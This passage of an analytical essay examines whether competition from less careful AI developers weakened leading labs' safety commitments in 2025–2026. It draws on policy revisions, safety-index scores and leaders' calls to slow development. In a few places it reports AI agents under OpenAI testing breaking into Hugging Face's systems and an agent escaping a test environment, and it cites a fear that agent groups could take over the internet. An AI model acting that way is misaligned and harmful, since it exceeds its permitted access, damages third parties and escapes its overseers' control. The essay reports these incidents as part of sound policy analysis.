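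Both accounts can be true. The earlier policy contained a clear rule for when to stop, but it also let Anthropic change that rule. One critic objected that a company hasn't committed itself if it can change the commitment at any time. Pledges in Han and colleagues' model needed a penalty for much the same reason. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it approved four revisions between April and July 2026, most of them minor. The main penalty for withdrawing a commitment is the loss of trust among staff, customers and the public, which wasn't enough to prevent Anthropic from changing the rule.

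The defence based on collective action is strongest if a pause would barely reduce the danger. If a careless rival would soon build the same system anyway, Anthropic would lose influence by pausing and give the public little extra time. The defence is weaker if rivals would respond to a pause by slowing down too, or if much of the danger came from the leader's own models. Anthropic's claim that a unilateral pause "could result in a world that is less safe" is therefore a prediction about its rivals, which February's change did not test.

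Anthropic also gave three reasons that weren't directly about careless rivals. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and away from safety regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

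These reasons make it hard to know how much of the change to attribute to competition, though they aren't wholly separate from it. A developer without rivals could treat every ambiguous test as a warning, and could wait for governments to help it secure its models, without falling behind. Even so, the laggard in this case was mostly hypothetical, and Anthropic might have rewritten the policy even if all its present rivals had been as careful as it was.

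### How safety policies spread upwards

The same competition can also spread caution. Anthropic claims that its first policy encouraged other developers to adopt broadly similar ones, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. The dates are consistent with this in OpenAI's case, as Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published the first version of its framework that December. But the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic, because government pressure might have led both companies to write such policies.

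OpenAI's footnotes to the 2025 version of its framework are better evidence. OpenAI wrote that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. So at least some details of safety policy have passed between competitors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the wider process a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. In the race models, this would make Safe more advantageous, since a careful developer gains staff that a careless one loses. Amodei gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest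 in the conclusion. He also acknowledges that a company has more influence over others when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

Practices that are easy to adopt or attractive to staff are the most likely to spread this way, and a long delay before release is neither. Anthropic's commitment to adopt rivals' better safety measures has a similar limit, because it applies only to measures that would be about as burdensome for Anthropic as for the rival, or less so, and it never requires a delay. Copying more careful rivals may therefore greatly improve developers' tests and filters without making developers much more willing to stop.

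Laws can extend safety frameworks to developers that wouldn't adopt them voluntarily. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. According to Anthropic, these laws require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A laggard covered by them must therefore publish a framework, though it may still write a weaker one than the leaders have.

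Developers can copy exceptions from each other's safety policies as easily as they copy safeguards. OpenAI published its adjustment clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and METR had earlier suggested wording for an escape clause that any developer could use. There is no sign that Anthropic copied OpenAI, but a company that models its safety policy on a leader's is likely to notice when the leader may set that policy aside.

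## What leading developers did under competition in 2025 and 2026

A developer may respond to a careless rival differently from how its written policy describes. A leading developer's conduct counts as erosion by a laggard only if it weakened a safety practice because of something a less careful and less capable rival had already done.

Outsiders can often find out what a company changed and when, but seldom why. Timing alone is weak evidence that a rival prompted the change, because developers release models so often that almost any change comes soon after a rival's release. An internal message naming the rival would be better evidence, as would the leader restoring the practice once the rival improved its own.

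This test leaves out displacement, in which a leader keeps its practices and loses ground. It also leaves out a leader that cuts precautions before any laggard has acted, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It doesn't count pressure from a careless rival as capable as the leader, because that pressure would remain even if every laggard left the industry.

### Releases and safety reports in 2025

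In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that other companies had failed to publish such reports or published them months after release. That same week, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework and dropped a rule against releasing models above "medium" risk. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, those trained further for a particular use.

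Some of these changes weakened a practice, though a company that published no report may still have run all the tests. It is much less clear whether a laggard caused them. OpenAI's stated reason for omitting the GPT-4.1 report was about the model, not a competitor. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, wrote on LinkedIn that competitive pressure governed its decisions, but OpenAI's competitors included Google and Anthropic, which were neither far behind nor especially careless.

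The most plausible laggard is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. OpenAI made its changes about three months later. The timing is consistent with DeepSeek having influenced them, but it is weak evidence because any other change that spring would also have come after the release.

DeepSeek's release also put pressure on its rivals for reasons that had little to do with safety. If DeepSeek had run a full set of tests and released the same model a month later, American companies would still have faced nearly the same low prices and lost nearly as much of their lead. Even a leader that admitted to hurrying because of DeepSeek might therefore have been responding to its progress rather than its carelessness. Blaming the carelessness would require evidence that DeepSeek caught up largely because it skipped precautions.

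### Whether the careful and the careless converged

If carelessness were spreading from the laggards to the leaders, the leaders should have become more like the laggards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades that allow a rough check. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Scores range from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table compares these scores with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, for the seven companies in both.

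| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The top three companies averaged 2.17 in 2025 and 2.32 in 2026, and none of their scores fell towards those of the four laggards, which still averaged about 0.8. The gap between the groups grew from 1.35 to 1.49, entirely because of xAI. Without xAI, it shrank from 1.48 to 1.43, because the other three laggards improved a little more than the leaders.

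The shorter trend is less encouraging. In the index's December 2025 edition, the top three developers got a C+ or C and the other five got a D or D− (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, grades had fallen for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and risen only for Meta, although the 2026 index lists OpenAI's new grade as C in one place and C+ in another. Reviewers may also have become stricter as the models grew more dangerous.

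These scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. In 2026, xAI failed for the first time to answer the institute's survey, which may explain part of its fall. The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents also found large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst. The gap between developers is therefore probably not just a result of how much they publish.

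### Promises to pause and bans on military work

An average over 37 indicators can rise while one important practice gets worse. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels, and some had cited competitors. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence collection, told Krishan (2026) in an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their promises entirely.

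This change looks more like erosion than any other in these two years, because four of the more careful developers weakened the same practice, the one most likely to make them lose their position. But no particular act by a laggard came first. The companies that cited competitors were mostly concerned about what a rival might do, and Anthropic said when it dropped its promise that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

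Another possible explanation doesn't involve a laggard. A promise to stop at a dangerous level is easy to keep while models are far below it. As models improved, the promise became harder to keep for all four companies at about the same time. Each might then have dropped it for fear of the other three, or simply because it wanted the revenue.

The same four companies once banned military uses of their models but had reversed those bans by 2026. They joined xAI and Mistral, to which the institute gave failing grades, in seeking defence contracts. Less careful companies were therefore already in the market, but the government also had a great deal of money to spend, and people disagree about whether military work is a safety lapse at all. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, even though rivals could take its place, and lost the contract.

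### The slowdown of 2026

In the second half of 2026, some leading developers became more cautious. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the incident had changed how AI developers thought about building larger systems safely.

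OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI had also found that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, its closest rival, did not slow down. It said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

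On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models' abilities. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about that summer. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved no better. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every frontier company to act as though the attack had happened to it.

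Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day he made it (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four leading developers that had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

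Neither reply set a date or a limit, so this support involved little commitment. Musk's might matter most if he meant it, because xAI had received a failing grade for safety two months earlier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader's willingness to wait depends on whether it expects its rival to slow down later, and three words on social media give it little reason to expect that.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would delay further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also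 moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

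But Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Anthropic could lose more time than that relative to its rivals. Still, it suggests that the company has sacrificed much less than it would have by halting all its work for six weeks.

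Anthropic is also experimenting with a less conspicuous measure that may matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait while AI took over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same modelling would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

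### What the leaders say about rivals that keep racing

Amodei's plan treats American and Chinese rivals differently. He wants the US government to compel American companies to adopt safety measures. Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and he called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Limiting the speed of progress would require agreement across the industry, some forms of which would be legally difficult without government support. By November he was proposing that the government be able to block a company from releasing or even training a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

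OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that cautious developers don't fall behind. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a test environment. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal names no initial limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty for a developer that ignores the rules. In the models of voluntary commitments, some firms sign and then cheat when pledges carry no penalty.

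In August, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that developers needed tools for coordinating their pace across companies and countries, according to Fortune (2026).

China poses a harder problem for both companies because American law cannot bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants the United States to seek an AI safety agreement with China while denying it advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to those chips and the tools for making them the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up.

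Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, American models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's, so slowing down by a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too. Lifland thinks the problem is worse, because he believes it would take many years to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

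Chinese developers might also slow down without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and may steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would leave them with less to copy. If a laggard can get to within eight months of the leader by copying but makes slow progress on its own, a leader that slows down loses much less of its lead than it would to a rival that advances independently, as rivals do in most of the race models. The argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure from outside.

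### Who gains from rules for everyone

Common rules may restrain careless laggards, but they may also protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. He objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked for a slower pace, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. In particular, the government would require Anthropic's competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

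Fixed costs illustrate the concern because they take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, however careful the company is. If the required audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 4%.

A rule that stops careless followers from catching up will nearly always help whoever is ahead, so the benefit to a leader is poor evidence that the rule is unnecessary. A better test is whether the rule would make the leader do anything new. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would, since Anthropic has so far adopted only 14 days and its training delay binds nobody else, whereas a duty to perform audits that Anthropic already performs would not. Leaders also don't always favour binding rules. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals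 for compulsory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company can restrain it without government backing, because the evaluators may hope to work there later. If he is right, Anthropic's unilateral step will reassure its rivals less than Amodei hopes.

### Pressure from equals, investors and governments

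Much of the competition that leaders describe comes from companies as capable as they are. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, he blamed a race between Anthropic and OpenAI and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. The two companies had the highest scores in the safety index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front lead other companies to race too, though they also lead them to copy its better practices. On this view, leaders can put competitive pressure on laggards, and most of that pressure would remain even if every careless laggard were removed.

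Investors may add to the pressure, but their influence is hard to see. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. The timing might have been bad, because the delay could disappoint shareholders, or it might equally have been convenient, because the sale was over. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and outsiders have little besides such statements to judge its motives by.

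The US government has both delayed AI releases and argued against a pause. It made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). The companies didn't choose these delays, and rivals' conduct had little to do with them. But in September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A company that wants to keep racing now has official support for citing a foreign laggard, whether or not that laggard is its real reason.

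The effect of laggards on the leaders is hard to isolate because there is no other AI industry to compare, where leaders face the same dangers and temptations without careless laggards behind them. With only three or four companies near the top, and one or two changes to any given practice, a pattern could easily be chance. The leaders' new caution in 2026 also doesn't prove that laggards had no effect, since the leaders might have slowed down sooner or more without them.

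The closest comparison is from August 2026, when OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not. Both had the same laggards behind them, so the laggards can't explain the difference. OpenAI probably paused because its own agents had just attacked another company. By November, Anthropic was holding back a training run, although it had not had an incident of its own.
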